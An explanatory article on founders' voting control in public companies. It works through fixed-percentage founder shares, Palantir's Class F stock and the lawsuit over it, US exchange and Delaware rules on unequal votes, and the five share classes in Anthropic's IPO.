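A director's extra board votes are secure only while shareholders cannot replace that director. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) describes a report that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times as many votes as standard shares. At that ratio, the team could outvote all other shareholders with 1% of the company. It is unclear whether the rest of the team also gave Murati proxies to vote their shares.

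Proxies would matter because much of the team has left. Fortune (2026) reported that Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Weng followed in July, according to Ramesh (2026). A co-founder who leaves for a competitor can keep voting any 100-vote shares they still own, unless a proxy, an agreement or the charter prevents it.

Investors may also try to change the terms. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that few investors would accept a board on which one founder wins every vote, because the other directors would have no real say in decisions such as when to sell the company. Garfinkle expected investors to ask for more conventional terms in later rounds if a company performed poorly. Thinking Machines has since discussed raising at least $1 billion more at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's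 *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. That is at least four times its 2025 valuation, which puts Murati in a strong position to keep her votes.

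## A founders' share with a fixed percentage of the vote

Even a 100-vote share carries a smaller percentage of the vote as a company issues more stock, because its votes stay at 100 while the total grows. With a fixed-percentage share, the charter sets the percentage, and the company recalculates for each shareholder vote how many votes the share needs to reach it. Under the ten-vote charter, Tern's founders could lose their majority if they sold shares or the company issued new stock, but neither would change the percentage carried by a fixed-percentage share.

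### The formula

Let *p* be the percentage, *F* the number of votes the share needs, and *O* all the other votes. The total is *F* + *O*, so *F* must equal *p*(*F* + *O*). Solving for *F* gives:

*F* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *O*

| Percentage of the total | Votes needed for every 100 other votes |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33.3 |
| 40% | 66.7 |
| 50.1% | 100.4 |
| 75% | 300 |
| 90% | 900 |

A share with a fixed 50.1% of the vote carries 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004, times as many votes as all the other shares combined. If Tern's 100 million shares had one vote each, an extra share with 50.1% of the total would carry 100.4 million votes. If Tern then sold 50 million new one-vote shares to the public, the extra share would carry 150.6 million votes.

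The founders' ordinary shares come on top. Tern's founders own a tenth of those, so they would have 50.1% from the special share and a tenth of the remaining 49.9%, or 55.1% in all. A charter can instead fix the percentage for all the founders' votes together, so that the special share only makes up the difference. If *G* is the number of votes on the founders' ordinary shares and *O* now counts only the outsiders' votes, then:

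*F* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *O* − *G*

For Tern at 50.1%, that is 90.4 million minus 10 million, or 80.4 million votes. Anthropic applies its 50.1% to the founders' share itself, while the software company Palantir fixes a percentage for its founders' total votes.

### How Palantir's founders share their votes

Palantir sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. It went public in September 2020 through a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell to the public and the company raises no money. Its three founders are Alexander Karp, the chief executive, Stephen Cohen, the president, and Peter Thiel, who chairs the board.

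Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020) describes three classes of common stock. Each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten. Class F shares have a variable number of votes, which brings the founders' combined votes to 49.999999% of the total. All three classes have the same economic rights.

Palantir's founders tied their votes together with two common devices, a voting trust and a voting agreement backed by proxies. Each founder put 335,000 ten-vote shares into the trust, and Palantir exchanged them for a total of 1,005,000 Class F shares. Wilmington Trust, a trust company, holds these as trustee. Under Palantir's *Voting Agreement* (2020), the founders also gave Wilmington Trust irrevocable proxies over most of their other shares, which it must vote the same way as the Class F shares. It has no discretion as trustee or as proxy holder.

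Before a meeting, each founder sends a written instruction on every item. If at least two instructions match, Wilmington Trust votes the whole block that way, including the third founder's shares, whatever he wanted.

The founders get the special votes only if they jointly hold at least 100 million shares, counting shares they have options to buy. If they hold fewer on the record date, which determines who can vote at a meeting, each Class F share has only ten votes.

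Some of Class F's powers do not depend on the percentage. Holders of a majority of the Class F shares must approve any preferred stock that Palantir issues and any action that shareholders take in writing, without a meeting.

### One vote, counted

Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the numbers for the annual meeting in June 2026. The outside shareholders had 2,282,041,040 votes, so the founders needed 2,282,040,948 (0.49999999/0.50000001 times as many) to have 49.999999% of the total. Their ordinary shares carried 1,016,238,156 votes, so Class F supplied the other 1,265,802,792, or about 1,260 votes a share.

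| Holder | Votes | Percentage of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares under the voting agreement | 931,470,615 | 20.4% |
| Thiel's shares outside the agreement | 84,767,541 | 1.9% |
| Class F | 1,265,802,792 | 27.7% |
| Everyone else | 2,282,041,040 | 50.0% |

The founders had 92 fewer votes than everyone else combined, out of more than 4.5 billion. An ordinary charter amendment proposed by the board needs a majority of all outstanding votes. If the founders had cast all their votes for one, they would have needed 47 more, which five Class B shares could supply. If they had opposed it, the outsiders could have passed it only by casting all but 45 of their own votes in favour. According to Palantir (2026), stock held by people other than its directors, executives and their affiliates was worth about $299 billion on 30 June 2025.

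For most other resolutions, which need a majority of the votes present, the formula counts only those votes. If 70% of the outside votes were present, Class F would drop to about 581 million votes, and the founders would again have just under half. Without this adjustment they would have 58.8%.

The adjustment does not apply to the election of directors, where the candidates with the most votes win. Class F keeps all its 1.27 billion votes in these elections, however few outsiders vote. If outsiders cast 70% of their votes, the founders cast 58.8% of the total, so a target just below half gives them a comfortable majority in the elections that matter most.

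Nasdaq, where Palantir's shares trade, requires most of a company's directors to be independent unless one group holds more than half the votes for directors. Palantir's founders hold less than half, so the rule applies, and four of the company's seven directors count as independent. The board can also dismiss managers, including founders, according to an exhibit to Palantir's 2024 annual report, but the founders largely decide who sits on the board.

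Leaving out options, the founders' shares in the 2026 count make up only 7.1% of the company, about 43 percentage points less than their share of the vote. Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2022) gave a similar count for November 2022, when they made up 11.0%. Over those three and a half years, the founders' holding shrank by a quarter and the company's share count rose by 15%. The number of votes per Class F share rose from about 899 to 1,260, which kept the founders' percentage of the vote the same.

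### Influence above the target

A founder can designate shares to stay outside the voting agreement, and Thiel has done so with about 58 million. He can vote these shares as he likes, even against the founders' block if his co-founders outvote him. The formula still subtracts them when it sets the Class F votes, so they do not lift the founders' total above 49.999999%. Neither Karp nor Cohen had any such shares at the 2026 meeting.

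The founders' total can also exceed the target when few outside votes are present. If fewer than about 45% of the outside votes are present for an ordinary resolution, the founders' Class A and Class B votes alone outnumber those outside votes. Class F then has no votes, but the formula does not reduce the votes of the founders' other shares.

The voting agreement also automatically leaves out shares if a founder has shared voting power over them but no authority to grant a proxy, as may happen when he manages an investment fund with others. Unless he designates those shares as excluded, the formula does not subtract them, and any influence he has over their votes comes on top of the 49.999999%.

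Shortly before the listing, The Motley Fool (2020) quoted an amended prospectus warning that Class A holders might struggle to work out their voting power before a meeting. One reason it gave was that the founders could "unilaterally adjust their total voting power" by excluding shares.

### The lawsuit over Class F

A committee of four independent Palantir directors negotiated the structure with the founders in the summer of 2020. Stockholders other than the founders then approved it by a majority of their votes, both overall and within each class of stock. But Palantir had linked the change to the listing, and many of these holders had contracts that restricted the sale of their shares, so they, unlike later buyers, had a reason to agree. The registration statement took effect on 22 September 2020 with Class F in place.

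Jason Hirsch bought Class A shares on the first day of trading and sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery six months later, on behalf of shareholders generally. Eric Gilbert, who had bought 500 shares, soon replaced him as plaintiff. According to the court's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Class Action* (2022), the plaintiff claimed that Class F was invalid under the sections of Delaware's corporation law on classes of stock, voting rights and the counting of votes, and asked the court to strike it from the charter.

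The main objection was that Palantir had given three named people a percentage of the vote instead of giving each share a number of votes. Saxena White's *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a summary by one of the plaintiff's law firms, argues that this "untethered" the founders' votes from how much stock they owned.

The founders did not dispute how the shares worked. FA Magazine's *Peter Thiel, Palantir Co-Founders Slam 'Emperor For Life' Claims* reported their argument that a Delaware charter may contain any term the law does not forbid, and that no law forbids tying rights to the holder's identity. They cited Ford Motor Company as a precedent, since its charter has guaranteed the Ford family 40% of the vote since the company went public in 1956. They also said that even if part of the structure were unlawful, the court should remove only that part with "a scalpel" and leave the rest of Class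 F in place.

The Ford example shows that the idea is old, though 40% leaves other shareholders considerably more room than 49.999999%. The court did not rule on either argument, so the case left undecided whether Delaware law permits a share like Class F. The court heard both sides' motions for judgment in October 2021, and the parties agreed in principle to settle the following January. The court approved the settlement in September 2022 and dismissed the case.

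The founders kept their percentage. In return, Palantir accepted several limits:

- Most transactions worth at least $50 million between Palantir and a founder need approval from an independent board committee or two-thirds of stockholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thiel, Palantir Co-Founders Settle 'Emperor for Life' Stock Suit* (2022). The settlement also set conditions for most changes of control.
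- An independent certifier has a role in the Class F calculation, and shareholders can demand the records behind it under the usual Delaware procedure for inspecting a company's books.
- The charter no longer presumes that the founders' side has reported its shareholdings correctly. It also requires the company to follow the counting procedure, where before it had only to use "reasonable best efforts".

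Palantir agreed not to weaken these terms materially until September 2027, five years after the judgment, unless the Class F shares convert into ordinary ten-vote shares before then. Shareholders received no money. Pappas (2022) reported in *Court Approves $5.5M Fee Award For Palantir Tech Settlement* that the court awarded $5.5 million to the lawyers and $5,000 to the plaintiff. The charter changes still needed shareholder approval, which they received in December 2022 (Palantir, 2022).

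Some investors still object. The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* criticises an "insider-controlled governance structure" and asks the independent directors for closer oversight. At the 2026 meeting, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) and the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace proposed reports on how customers' use of Palantir's products affects human rights. The board recommended voting against both proposals. If the founders did so, each proposal would need almost every other vote present to pass.

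### If the founders sell almost everything

With no minimum shareholding, founders could sell all their shares outside Class F and keep their full percentage of the vote. Palantir's founders have to keep 100 million shares, but selling down to that number doesn't reduce their combined percentage. Fortune (2026) reported that Thiel had adopted a plan to sell up to two million shares by March 2027. If he sold all two million and each carried one vote, the founders would lose two million votes and outsiders would gain two million, so Class F would gain about four million to restore the balance. When a ten-vote share converts to a one-vote share on sale, the founders lose ten votes and outsiders gain one, so Class F gains about eleven.

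If the founders' holdings fall below the minimum, their share of the vote drops suddenly. With their present holdings but only ten votes per Class F share, they would have 31% of the vote instead of 50%. They therefore have a strong reason to keep at least 100 million shares between them and to make sure that no founder sells too many.

The voting agreement covers the case where a founder sells his shares. Suppose the group must hold at least 100 million shares, and one founder's portion of that minimum is 40 million. He sells everything, and the other two hold 70 million between them, which leaves the group 30 million short. If the shortfall lasts six months, the other two can force him out of the group. The minimum then falls by his portion to 60 million. The remaining two hold more than that, so they get back the full 49.999999% of the vote.

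### If the founders disagree

If Karp and Cohen want a charter amendment and Thiel does not, the block still votes in favour, including Thiel's shares under the agreement, but he can vote his excluded shares against it. On the 2026 figures, the block has 48.1% of the total vote, so Karp and Cohen would need about 85 million outside votes instead of 47 million. That is still less than 4% of the votes outsiders hold.

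If the three founders give three different instructions (one for, one against, one abstaining), the block abstains on most matters, which has the same effect as voting against. In an election of directors, the block withholds its votes, so the votes of outside shareholders and of Thiel's excluded shares determine who is elected.

A founder who is repeatedly outvoted by the other two can leave the agreement at any time. The two who remain must then agree with each other, so either can defeat almost any proposal except the election of a director. If a second founder leaves, the last one decides alone how the whole block votes.

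If a founder leaves the agreement, the block keeps its percentage of the vote as long as the remaining founders meet their reduced minimum. The departing founder's shares count as outsiders' votes, and Class F gains votes to compensate. If he still voted with the other two, the three would together have a clear majority, which they cannot have in most votes while all three are bound by the agreement.

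### If the company doubles its share count

If Palantir issued another 2.4 billion one-vote shares to outsiders, perhaps to buy a company its own size, the founders' stake would fall from 7.1% to about 3.6%. If Class F had ten votes a share, their vote would fall to 18%. Under the formula, Class F's votes would instead rise from 1.27 billion to about 3.66 billion, or about 3,600 a share, and the founders would still have 49.999999% of the vote.

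The minimum shareholding would stay at 100 million shares even if the company issued enough new shares to double the total. The charter adjusts the minimum for stock splits, which give every holder more shares in proportion, but not for new shares that dilute the founders. The minimum was about 6.3% of the company at the listing in 2020 and is 4.2% now. After a doubling, it would be 2.1%.

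## Why unequal votes are set up before a company lists

Delaware law lets a company adopt almost any voting structure that its shareholders approve. Stock exchanges accept a company that already has unequal votes when it lists, but they generally stop a listed company from taking votes away from its existing public shareholders. Palantir's founders obtained their Class F shares shortly before the company listed, and Anthropic planned to issue its founders' share immediately before completing its IPO.

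### Whose consent a company needs

A private company can change its voting rights by amending its charter if its board and existing shareholders agree. Founders, employees and a few funds usually hold most of the votes. The funds have lawyers and can ask for something in return, but they may agree because they want the IPO to happen. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported the plan a month before Anthropic published its prospectus.

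People who buy in the IPO never vote on the charter, but they can offer a lower price if they dislike its terms. When they do, the founders bear part of the cost of their control. Suppose investors would pay $50 for a Tern share with equal votes but only $48 if the founders have control. Tern then raises $40 million less from its 20 million new shares, and the founders' 10 million shares are worth $20 million less.

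If Tern listed with equal votes and gave the founders control a year later, the new shareholders would already have paid $50. They could vote against the change, but someone with a few hundred shares has little reason to study it. The appeals judge Williams (1990), in *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, described the SEC's concern that even a properly run vote with full disclosure could harm shareholders. Bainbridge (1991), in *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4*, thought the SEC had misidentified the problem, which he saw mainly as a conflict of interest, because the managers who propose the change gain control from it.

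Bainbridge describes how managers could gain votes without appearing to take any. The company gives every shareholder new ten-vote shares as a dividend, and these convert to one-vote shares when sold, as usual. Suppose Tern lists with equal votes and then issues one ten-vote share for every existing share. At first, the founders still have 10% of the votes. Once outsiders have sold all their ten-vote shares and the founders have kept theirs, the founders have 110 million votes against 180 million, or 37.9% of the total, while still owning only 10% of the company.

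### The New York Stock Exchange's long resistance

By 1900 most American companies gave each share one vote. But state law allowed other arrangements, and a growing number of companies sold non-voting stock to the public. William Ripley, a Harvard political economist, called such stock the "crowning infamy" in a series of moves to disenfranchise investors.

The dispute reached a crisis in 1925, when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) agreed to list the carmaker Dodge Brothers. Dodge had sold the public $130 million of bonds, preferred stock and non-voting common stock. An investment bank controlled the company through voting shares it had bought for $2.25 million, less than 2% of the two sums combined. After a public outcry, the exchange announced in January 1926 that it would give "careful thought to the matter of voting control" when considering new listings.

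The practice continued after that statement. At least 288 companies issued shares with limited or no votes between 1927 and 1932, according to Bainbridge, who thinks the Great Depression did more than the exchange to end it. The NYSE adopted a flat ban on listing non-voting common stock in 1940 but made occasional exceptions, most prominently for Ford in 1956. One survey found only 30 companies with non-voting or dual-class common stock on American markets between 1940 and 1978.

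Unequal votes returned in the 1980s because managers feared hostile takeovers, in which a bidder buys enough shares to replace the board against its wishes. A bidder cannot remove managers who hold most of the votes. In 1984 General Motors announced a second class of common stock with half a vote per share, which broke the NYSE's equal-vote rule. The exchange was competing for listings with Nasdaq, which had no such rule, and was reluctant to expel one of the country's largest companies. It did not enforce the rule, and two years later it asked the SEC to let it relax the rule. Another 34 companies created dual-class structures between March 1986 and May 1987.

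### Rule 19c-4 and its defeat

The SEC instead adopted its own rule, Rule 19c-4, in July 1988. It required exchanges to refuse a listing to any American company that took action "nullifying, restricting or disparately reducing" the votes per share of its existing public shareholders. The ban also covered "the continuance of the listing" (LegalFix, *§ 240.19c-4*), so a listed company that took such action would be delisted, even if its shareholders had approved it. But the rule presumptively allowed a company to issue shares with unequal votes in its IPO, and to sell new shares later with fewer votes than the existing ones.

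The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule and won in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the SEC amend an exchange's rules on its own initiative, but only to further the purposes of the Act. The SEC relied mainly on its power over proxy voting, which it said Congress had granted to ensure "fair shareholder suffrage".

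Williams, writing for the court, replied that Congress's central concern in that part of the Act was disclosure. Rule 19c-4 went further, because it banned some divisions of voting power even when fully informed shareholders had approved them. State law had traditionally governed such questions. If the SEC could regulate them by controlling access to the stock market, it could regulate independent directors and shareholder quorums the same way, and so create a federal company law that Congress had never authorised. The only limit the SEC suggested was that the one-share-one-vote rule had a special history, but the court found just a few favourable references to that rule in 9,500 pages of Senate testimony.

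The court did not say whether equal voting was a good idea. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Allows Unequal Voting Rights on Stock* (1990) quoted Howard Sherman, of a firm that advises shareholders on voting, who called the ruling "a dark day in corporate governance".

### The exchanges' own rules

The ruling stopped the SEC from imposing the rule, but an exchange could still adopt one itself and ask the SEC to approve it. According to a 1991 speech published by the SEC, the NYSE had already adopted the exact text of Rule 19c-4 while the court case was pending. In 1994 the SEC approved a common policy for the main American markets, and it remains the basis of today's rules.

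Nasdaq's version is Rule 5640. Securities Law Blog's *Nasdaq And NYSE MKT Voting Rights Rules* (2019) quotes its central sentence, under which the votes of existing holders of publicly traded common stock "cannot be disparately reduced or restricted through any corporate action or issuance". The rule lists four examples:

- a plan that gives more votes to shares people have held for longer
- a cap on the votes of large shareholders
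- an issue of super-voting stock
- an offer to exchange existing shares for shares with fewer votes

Nasdaq's guidance describes the policy as more flexible than Rule 19c-4. A company that already has super-voting shares can generally issue more of them, because the ban on super-voting stock is aimed mainly at new classes. A company can also sell new non-voting shares, as Alphabet does, since the existing shares keep their votes. Even if the exchange rule allows a new class, shareholders may sue, as they did before Facebook dropped its plan for a non-voting class in 2017.

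Nasdaq can delist a company that breaks the rule, but it cannot cancel shares that are valid under Delaware law. The threat of delisting is usually enough to make a company comply if its investors expect to be able to sell their shares at any time.

Whenever a company with a fixed-percentage share issues ordinary shares to outsiders, the existing public shareholders' percentage of the vote falls and the founders' does not. This probably isn't a disparate reduction under the rule, though it looks like one, because it results from a charter term that was in force when those shareholders bought, so the company takes away nothing they had. Palantir's Class F shares have gained hundreds of votes each since the company listed, and its stock still trades on Nasdaq, which supports this reading.

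### What a Delaware charter may contain

The exchanges' rules matter so much because Delaware's own limits are loose. Section 151(a) of the state's corporation law allows shares with full, limited or no votes, and the Delaware Supreme Court has read it broadly.

In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), Justice Herrmann considered a share that resembles Anthropic's. Two families, the Cohens and the Lehrmans, had equal votes in the grocery company Giant Food, and each elected two directors. To prevent deadlock, all the voting shareholders agreed in 1949 to create a single share that elected a fifth director. The share paid no dividends, and its holder would get only the $10 face value if the company dissolved. The company issued it to its lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, who elected himself as the fifth director.

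Danzansky had no deadlock to break until October 1964, when the board made him president by three votes to two over the objections of the Lehrman directors. Jacob Lehrman then sued, arguing among other things that the share was a disguised voting trust and that a share could not carry votes without a real stake in the company. The court rejected both arguments. The families still voted their own shares as they liked, so they had transferred no votes to a trustee. Section 151(a) permits stock "having voting rights only", just as it permits stock with no votes, and having only one such share made no legal difference.

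This ruling covers the lack of economic rights in the founders' share at Anthropic, but not the share's changing number of votes. The leading case on variable votes is *Providence and Worcester Co. v. Baker* (1977), about a railroad company whose charter limited the votes of large shareholders. Each holder had one vote per share for the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that, so someone with 1,050 shares had 50 + 1,000/20 = 100 votes. No holder could cast votes equal to more than a quarter of all the shares.

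The trustees of Penn Central, a bankrupt railroad that held shares in the company, argued that all shares in a class must have the same votes. The Court of Chancery agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed in an opinion by Chief Justice Herrmann. He reasoned that the charter limited the rights of the stockholder and did not vary the voting power of the stock itself, since the same share would carry a full vote if a smaller holder owned it. Section 212(a) lets a charter depart from one vote per share, and section 151(a) did not prohibit these limits.

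### How far the reasoning reaches

Read literally, the *Providence* opinion offers little support for a fixed-percentage share. The terms of the stock make such a share's votes vary, no matter who holds it, and Herrmann contrasted that kind of variation with the limits he upheld. But a class with only one share avoids the objection in that case, because the class has no other share with different voting rights. It would therefore satisfy even the Court of Chancery's stricter view that voting rights may differ only between classes.

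A more recent decision, *Colon v. Bumble, Inc*, offers firmer support. Vice Chancellor Laster (2023) upheld the charter of the dating-app company Bumble, which gives ten votes to each share held by the founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, or the investment firm Blackstone, and one vote to each share held by anyone else. Together, the two had 92.2% of the votes. A shareholder had argued that a charter cannot reserve extra votes for a closed group.

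Laster disagreed, finding the distinction between a stockholder's votes and a share's votes meaningless when the charter determines both. He relied instead on section 151(a), which since 1983 has let voting rights depend on "facts ascertainable outside" the charter, provided the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the votes. The charter can set out a formula instead of a number of votes. The formula must be the same for every share in the class, but the results can differ. By this reasoning, a charter could even give three named people ten votes per share.

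A share with 50.1% of the vote fits this account well. Its voting power depends on one outside fact, the number of other votes, which the company can count on the record date, and the formula takes one line of arithmetic. Palantir's formula is easier to challenge as unclear, because its result also depends on which shares the founders exclude and, for most resolutions, on how many outside votes are present.

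Some doubt remains because no Delaware court has ruled on a share with all these features. Bumble's extra votes are a multiple of a real stake, and they end after seven years or if the two holders' combined stake falls below 7.5%. The railroad's charter reduced large holders' voting power, although Laster saw no legal difference between adding votes and removing them. *Lehrman* upheld a share that had votes without a stake, but it elected only one of five directors, and all the voting shareholders had consented to it. Laster's decision also comes from a trial court, so the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree.

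Delaware courts ask whether a company has used a power fairly, as well as whether the statute allows it. Laster expressly left open whether votes based on identity could be inequitable in some situations. Someone who bought Anthropic shares with the 50.1% printed on the prospectus's cover would have a weak complaint about the share's existence, but a stronger one about how the founders used it.

### Controlled companies

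Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent, and requires independent directors to oversee executive pay and the choice of board candidates. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or other company holds more than 50% of the voting power for electing directors. The reasoning is that someone with a majority can choose the board anyway. A controlled company's audit committee, which checks its accounts, must still consist of independent directors.

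Palantir's founders fall just short of a majority of the votes. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1%, but only in elections for a minority of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority of the board through its Class T share.

Whether such a block qualifies depends on what "voting power for the election of directors" means. The Founder LLC has more than half of the votes that shareholders cast in general elections, which is enough if the phrase refers to those votes but not if it means the power to fill the board. On a board of seven with four Class T directors, for example, the founders' share could decide only three seats. The trust would fill the other four by itself, so it would have a better claim to control, provided that Nasdaq counts a trust as a "company" for this purpose.

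Anthropic states on the cover of its October prospectus that it is "considered a 'controlled company'" under Nasdaq's requirements, but it does not name the controlling holder there. The holder's identity would matter if the founders' share ever lapsed. Anthropic would keep its status if the trust is the controlling holder, but if the founders are, it would lose the status and have up to a year to meet the ordinary independence rules. A controlled company may also follow those rules voluntarily, so the label alone is weak evidence of how independent a board is.

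### Index rules

Index providers can leave out companies with unequal votes, even when the law and the exchanges allow them. Funds that track an index buy shares of every company in it, so an excluded company loses a large group of automatic buyers.

After Snap sold only non-voting shares in its 2017 IPO, S&P Dow Jones Indices used this power. That July it closed the S&P 500 and its indexes of smaller American companies to new members with more than one share class. Existing members such as Alphabet and Facebook kept their places, so the largest dual-class companies were not penalized. S&P reversed the policy in April 2023. Dual-class listings remained common among technology companies while it was in force, which suggests that the threat of exclusion changed few founders' minds.

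FTSE Russell's rule that public shareholders must hold at least 5% of the votes, which keeps Snap out of its indexes, also dates from 2017 and applies to companies from developed markets. Anthropic's structure makes that minimum harder to reach than equal votes would. As Lichtenberg notes, the Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote, so public shareholders need about 10% of those shares (5/49.9) to hold 5% of all votes. This could matter soon after an IPO, when insiders and early investors still hold most of the stock, but a company whose shares trade widely can easily meet the requirement.

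Index providers changed some of their inclusion rules again in 2026. Axios suggested in June that Anthropic and OpenAI might benefit from listing after SpaceX, because investors would already have seen how the new rules worked.

### Listing rules abroad

Other markets now also allow unequal votes, but with more conditions than the United States. In Britain, the listing rules in force since July 2024 do not limit the number of votes per share. Shares with extra votes must exist when the company lists, and only certain holders may have them. Founders who are directors can keep their extra votes indefinitely, but institutional investors lose theirs after ten years.

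A 2024 European Union directive requires member states to let companies adopt multiple-vote shares when they first seek to have their shares traded on certain markets, mainly those for smaller companies. Governments had until 5 December 2026 to write it into national law. Governments must also limit the effect of the extra votes, either by capping the ratio between share classes or by requiring major decisions to pass a further test, such as a separate vote of each class. The directive leaves the rules for the main exchanges to each country.

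Hong Kong was stricter when it admitted dual-class companies in 2018. It capped shares at ten votes each and required the holders of the extra votes to be directors who together owned at least 10% of the company at listing. A holder who left the board lost the extra votes. Anthropic's founders own roughly the required 10%, but their single share would have been ruled out because it carries more than ten votes.

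## Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes while the company was private. Common shareholders elected two of its seven directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, his sister, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Investors with preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect the other four. After the IPO, the trust still elects four directors. The founders' single share now carries a majority of the votes for the other three seats, including the one that investors used to fill.

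### From the first reports to the first trades

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing stock with extra votes for Amodei and his co-founders, to help shield them from pressure by outside shareholders. One person told The Information that the founders owned little of their company compared with others, which made the extra votes more important to them.

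In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its seven founders. Later that month, Reuters saw a copy of the prospectus and described a single share with 50.1% of the vote and the company that would hold it. Ya Libnan ran the Reuters story in full as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

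Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October without a price. On 10 November it offered 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT.

The sale closed on 20 November. By then the underwriters, the banks that sold the shares, had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to 1,127 million (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of these, and the company issued the rest. Anthropic also sold 313 million Class N shares to seven business partners at the same price. The two sales raised $119.5 billion before fees, of which Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion, according to *Anthropic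 After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The stock closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

### The five classes

The cover of Anthropic's October prospectus describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
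| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the total on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

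Only Classes A and N carry economic rights, so Classes E, F and T can be left out of the share count when calculating what an Anthropic share is worth. The founders and the trust exercise most of their power through two shares that will never pay a dividend.

Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into the Public Benefit Fund, about 5% of the company and more than three times any single founder's holding. Because these are Class N shares, they carry no votes on ordinary matters. If they had been Class A shares, whoever ran the fund would have been one of the largest voters among ordinary shareholders.

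### Why Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares

Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as "primarily strategic business partners". Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic computing power, and Google's Gemini models compete with Claude. If their shares carried votes, the two companies would help decide who sits on Anthropic's board and whether it merges with another company.

Competition law gives the partners their own reason to accept non-voting shares. American merger rules can require a large investor to notify the antitrust authorities before it buys voting shares, but generally not before it buys non-voting ones. Having no votes also makes it easier for an investor to argue to a regulator that it cannot influence a company's decisions. Amazon's contract also caps its holding at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

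The partners give up little money because Class N shares generally convert to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Google can therefore sell its shares at the market price, but it cannot convert them and vote them itself.

Partners can still influence Anthropic through their contracts, whether or not they have votes, because a company that depends on a supplier for chips and credit has to consider that supplier's wishes. Rijo explains that the chipmaker Broadcom has committed up to $42 billion in loans to cover the rent on equipment it leases to Anthropic. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion of stock. According to Zinner, that purchase halved the further funding Anthropic could request from Google, to $10 billion.

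The founders have 50.1% of the votes, and Class N affects only how the other 49.9% is divided. With the partners excluded, Class A holders share that 49.9%, which matters most when the founders cannot agree.

### A merger vote, step by step

Suppose Anthropic's board agrees to a merger and asks shareholders to approve it. Approval requires a majority of all outstanding votes, and Class F carries 50.1% of them.

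Any four of the seven founders can decide how the LLC casts its Class F votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that if no position has a majority, the LLC must use mirror voting, splitting the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Suppose every Class A holder votes, with 40% of their votes for the merger and 60% against. The result then depends on the founders:

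| Founders' decision | Class F votes for | Class F votes against | All votes for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 3 against | 50.1% | 0% | 70.1% | Approved |
| 3 for, 4 against | 0% | 50.1% | 20.0% | Rejected |
| 3 for, 3 against, 1 abstaining | 20.0% | 30.1% | 40.0% | Rejected |

In the 4–3 vote, the four founders in favor own about 7% of the company, yet the merger would pass by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A holder opposed it. The other three founders could vote their own Class A shares against the merger, unless an agreement prevents them, but it would still pass.

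In the 3–3 vote, one founder's abstention leaves the decision to the Class A holders. The Class F votes then double each side's total without changing the outcome. The same would happen if three founders were in favour, two were against and two abstained, because three is not a majority of seven. An abstention therefore makes it harder for either side to control the share.

When Palantir's three founders all disagree, their block of votes in effect opposes most proposals, but a divided founder group at Anthropic cannot stop a proposal that Class A holders support. Anthropic's founders still have some influence in that case, because their Class A shares count towards the Class A vote, which the LLC copies.

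When turnout is low, the result of mirror voting can depend on how the LLC treats shares that aren't voted. Suppose holders of only 70% of the Class A shares vote, and 60% of those votes favour the merger. That is 42% of all Class A votes, too few to approve a merger in a company with one class of shares. If the LLC copies only the votes cast, it would cast 60% of Class F's votes in favour, bringing the total to about 51% of all outstanding votes, and the merger would pass. If the LLC also left 30% of its votes unused, to match the absent shareholders, the total would stay at 42% and the merger would fail.

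When at least four founders agree, low turnout among Class A holders increases the founders' share of the votes cast. Class F's 50.1% is a share of all outstanding voting power, so if 30% of Class A votes are not cast, Class F has 58.9% of the votes that are. Palantir's formula removes this advantage on most resolutions.

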